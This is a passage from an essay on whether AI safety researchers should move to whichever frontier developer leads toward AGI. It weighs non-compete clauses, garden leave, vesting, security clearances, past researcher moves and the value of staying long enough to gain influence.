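A year is short enough, though, for a researcher who would be content to join any of the likely leaders. Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 74 percent chance of developing AGI first in August 2025 and 81 percent in mid-2026. Because that total changes slowly, a move based on it will probably still make sense when she arrives. By the mid-2026 odds, moving from a company with a 2 percent chance to Google DeepMind would raise her chance of working at the first developer of AGI by 31 percentage points. Moving there from OpenAI would raise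 it by only 11 or 12 points, and the odds could reverse before she had settled in.

### Leaving the old employer

The six months in the example come from Google DeepMind, where some British contracts contain non-compete clauses that stop people from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that individual contributors on projects such as Gemini often face six months, and senior researchers may face a year. Some spend the time on "garden leave", when the company pays them in full not to work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google defended the clauses as standard. For a senior researcher with a one-year clause, the example's total rises from 12 months to 18.

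British courts enforce non-competes that are a reasonable way to protect the employer's legitimate interests. California bans non-competes, so staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco can move to a rival much sooner. Jan Leike announced his new job at Anthropic less than two weeks after his last day at OpenAI in May 2024.

These rules slow a move from London to San Francisco much more than a move the other way, so someone unsure which company will lead has a reason to start in California. She could still join Google DeepMind, which has a safety team in the Bay Area. California's ban would presumably cover her there.

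The British rules may soon change. Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* lists several options the government published in November 2025, including a complete ban, a limit on length, and a ban below a certain salary combined with a three-month limit above it. AI researchers earn far more than any likely threshold, so the combined option would limit their non-competes to three months and cut the example to nine months.

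On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses. Crane (2026) noted in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that Burnham gave no details of how the law would work. The Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

A ban on non-competes might not let a researcher change jobs any sooner. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead. An employer can write a long notice period into the contract and keep a departing researcher on the payroll, away from both her old work and her new job. In a letter in September, twenty company founders also asked for an end to long notice periods and garden leave, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported. A start-up founded by former Google DeepMind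 staff published the letter. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since said the government will look at long notice periods too.

People may stay for financial reasons even where the law lets them move. Developers usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over about four years. If the specialist received $4 million in shares vesting evenly over four years and left after 18 months, she would give up $2.5 million. A rival developer can make up the loss with a new grant. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that people who move from one top developer to another usually get a huge bonus. Nonprofits and governments can't match that, so unvested shares are a bigger obstacle to joining an outside evaluator than to joining the leader.

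Contracts can also limit what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. At Google DeepMind, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military work and spoke publicly in spite of her contract. This autumn, her colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found clauses that banned them for life from criticizing the company, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*.

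Google told staff that it doesn't apply the restriction to people who have left, and it has dropped that part from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one employee as saying that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Such a clause doesn't delay a move to the leader, but a researcher who obeys it can't tell the public why she left and might hesitate to warn her new colleagues about mistakes she saw at her old company.

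### Getting into the new one

Two months is a plausible guess for how long hiring normally takes, but well-known people can move faster. OpenAI's safety team contacted Turner, who says he declined and was unemployed when he wrote his essay. A developer can also hire a whole team at once. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from the start-up Contextual AI and license its technology for roughly $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). A leader that urgently wanted safety researchers could try a similar deal, though another frontier developer would be much less willing than a start-up to give up its staff.

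During a takeoff, the leader would have less reason to hire anyone. Its AI would be doing most of the research, its staff would have little time to train newcomers, and any new hire could leak its methods. It might stop hiring, or hire only people its managers already knew.

Security checks could take longer than the takeoff. A US top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and non-citizens generally can't get one. Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. If the government began treating the leader's internal models as classified, a British or Canadian safety researcher might be unable to join the leader at all.

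A newcomer who passes the checks might still be kept off the most important work. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* feared that a small trusted group might run the most advanced project, and such a group would be unlikely to include someone who had joined from a competitor a month earlier. The four months allowed for learning and building trust may therefore be too short during a takeoff, when managers have the most to lose by trusting the wrong person.

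The example also leaves out the time people take to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He had begun to consider leaving before the company's board crisis of November 2023, so he took at least five months to decide. He later wished he had left sooner. Turner first considered leaving in February 2026, when he realized that Google would probably sign the Pentagon deal. He believes he would have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed. A researcher who took five months to be sure which company was leading, and then a year to move, would need 17 months of warning.

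### Who has moved, and why

Safety researchers change employers fairly often, so the barriers don't stop people who really want to leave. But a move works as a hedge only if researchers choose their new employer based on who is likely to lead, and few of the best-known moves were made that way.

The most important move was away from the leader. In late 2020 and early 2021, Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They had lost confidence in OpenAI's direction and wanted to work with people they trusted. Someone trying to stay with the leader in 2021 would have had little reason to follow them to a company that had no model.

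Leike, too, left the leading company, because of its attitude to safety. Anthropic took first place three weeks after he joined, which nobody could have counted on. In the 921 days from his joining to December 5, 2026, Anthropic led alone for about 170 days, not counting any time since early September, and OpenAI led for at least 619. Staying at OpenAI would have been the better choice if he had only wanted to work at the leading company.

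Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. He described those who left as giving up individually. He couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and wasn't ready for it. Someone who wanted to be at the leader during a takeoff would treat OpenAI's closeness to AGI as a reason to stay. Another former employee, commenting on *Ten people on the inside*, said that untrustworthy leadership was a significant reason for leaving, but that OpenAI's safety policies were not.

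Several of these people went to Anthropic, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Anthropic led the ECI when he moved in August 2024, but the reasons he gave were to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines, which had no model at the time. Under the example's assumptions, he would have had about two fully useful months at Anthropic.

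Others went to organizations outside the race. A reply to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* gives three examples. Paul Christiano left OpenAI for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and then founded METR. Like Benton's move to METR, these moves can be a hedge even if they were made for other reasons.

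Staff continued to move between developers in both directions in 2026. In January, Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research at OpenAI on how its models should respond to distressed users, joined Leike's team at Anthropic. In February, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for its plans against severe risks. OpenAI led the ECI in both months, so Scandinaro moved toward the leader and Vallone moved away from it. However, he also got a much bigger job, and she joined a former colleague.

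Turner left Google DeepMind because of the Pentagon contract, not to join another developer. He had belonged to the Bay Area team that was supposed to make the company more attractive to safety researchers. Liguori, who wasn't a safety researcher, left for a similar reason. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her objection to current military contracts with fears about a future AI catastrophe.

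In the cases with a stated motive, people mostly went where they trusted the leadership or expected to do better work. But these cases may give a misleading picture, because people who leave on principle are more likely to explain themselves in public than people who leave for a better offer, which may come from a company that can pay more because it is ahead.

A researcher can have a good reason to move to Anthropic whether it is first or third. But someone who moves for such a reason has replaced one bet on a developer with another, rather than following the leader. If many colleagues do the same, the field will be less prepared for a different developer to lead.

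### The case for staying

The strongest reason not to keep moving to whichever developer is leading is that influence takes time to build, so someone who moves every year may have good contacts at four companies but no say in decisions at any of them. Colleagues bring problems to people whose judgment they have seen tested, and a researcher who has been through several releases knows which manager can delay one.

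Demis Hassabis came to a similar view about his own position, according to a passage from *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes. Hassabis had tried to get DeepMind a semi-independent board after Google bought it. When that failed, he decided to work more closely with Google and build up successes there. "You can't just talk about trust," he said. "You have to earn it." He wanted to be part of the discussion when a safety issue arose.

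A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher's influence after *t* years at a company, as a share of the most she could ever have, is

1 − e^(−*t*/2)

The researcher has 39 percent of her full influence after one year at a company, 63 percent after two and 86 percent after four. If she has stayed four years at a company with a 40 percent chance of leading, her expected influence at the leader is 0.4 × 0.86, or about 35 percent. A colleague who moved to another company a year ago has only 39 percent of his full influence, even if he chose correctly. To match her, he would need to be about 88 percent sure that his new company will lead.

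The calculation assumes that time at a company produces influence, which Turner doubts. Hassabis had been at the table for every military contract Turner discusses, more than 600 employees had signed a letter against classified work, and Turner had taken a detailed proposal to senior executives. The Pentagon deal still contained no binding ethical limits. Turner concludes that a seat at the table didn't work, though he accepts that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, and that Google had withdrawn from a $100 million drone competition in February after an internal ethics review. Safety staff may also have more authority over whether to let a model run its own research than over military contracts.

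Safety researchers can lose influence without changing employers. In August 2026, Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes concerns that the team will lose access and independence. DeepMind's researchers could have less reason to show an unreleased model to someone in another division, even if she had spent five years earning their trust.

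Staying with one developer still seems a better plan than moving to whichever one is ahead, though long service isn't a guarantee. A researcher with real influence at one of the three likely leaders should usually stay unless her employer falls far behind or stops listening to her. Someone who has been there for six months and has little influence has less to lose by moving.

### Keeping the option open

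A researcher can stay where she is and still shorten her switching time in case she needs to move. How much this helps depends on the warning. If a warning is equally likely to run out in any month, and lasts *m* months on average, the chance that it outlasts a switching time of *S* months is

e^(−*S*/*m*)

The table uses an average warning of six months if the leader becomes clear well before the takeoff, and two months if the leader becomes clear only after the takeoff has begun. The hiring and learning times are still assumptions.

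| Situation | Hiring + leaving + learning, in months | Chance of arriving in time, 6-month warning | Chance, 2-month warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher, DeepMind in London | 2 + 12 + 4 = 18 | 5% | under 1% |
| Individual contributor, DeepMind in London | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 | 14% | under 1% |
| The same person with a three-month legal limit | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 22% | 1% |
| Researcher in California | 2 + 0.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 34% | 4% |
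| Loan to the leader, arranged in advance | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 85% | 61% |

Removing the researcher's non-compete helps a good deal if the warning is long. If it is short, only an arrangement made beforehand gives her a reasonable chance of moving to the leader.

The easiest time to improve a contract is before signing it. Nando de Freitas, a former director at Google DeepMind, advised researchers not to sign contracts with these restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* points out that refusing is harder for people who urgently need an income. The specialist has two other offers, so she can ask Google DeepMind for a shorter notice period, full pay during any restriction, or an exception for safety jobs at other developers. She could also ask for shares that vest monthly, since annual vesting gives people a reason to delay leaving until the next vesting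 date.

Savings make it easier to give up unvested shares or spend some months without a job. Anthropic's shares now trade on an exchange, so its staff may find it easier to build savings once any restrictions on selling end. Savings can also shorten the months of indecision before a move, though not the time it takes to learn a new system afterward.

Contacts at several developers could save more time. A manager who has written a paper with the specialist already knows whether her work is good, so hiring is quicker and she starts with some trust. Experience with tools that many developers use, such as Inspect and Petri, would leave her less to learn. She can gain both in her current job if her employer lets her collaborate with competitors.

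The last row of the table depends on a secondment, in which an employer lends someone to another organization for a fixed time. Two developers could agree that if one fell well behind on a specified measure, it would lend some of its safety staff to the other. Those staff could complete the security checks in advance and visit the other developer for a few weeks each year to get to know its systems and people. No frontier developers seem to have publicly announced such an agreement.

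Lending staff to the leader would be hard to negotiate, as the failed testing contract between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. The leader would worry that borrowed staff might take its secrets home, and the follower would lose skilled people when it most wanted to catch up. More modestly, each developer could promise not to enforce non-competes against safety researchers who join another developer's safety team. Google DeepMind could make that promise by itself, which would cut the time to move in the example from twelve months to about six.
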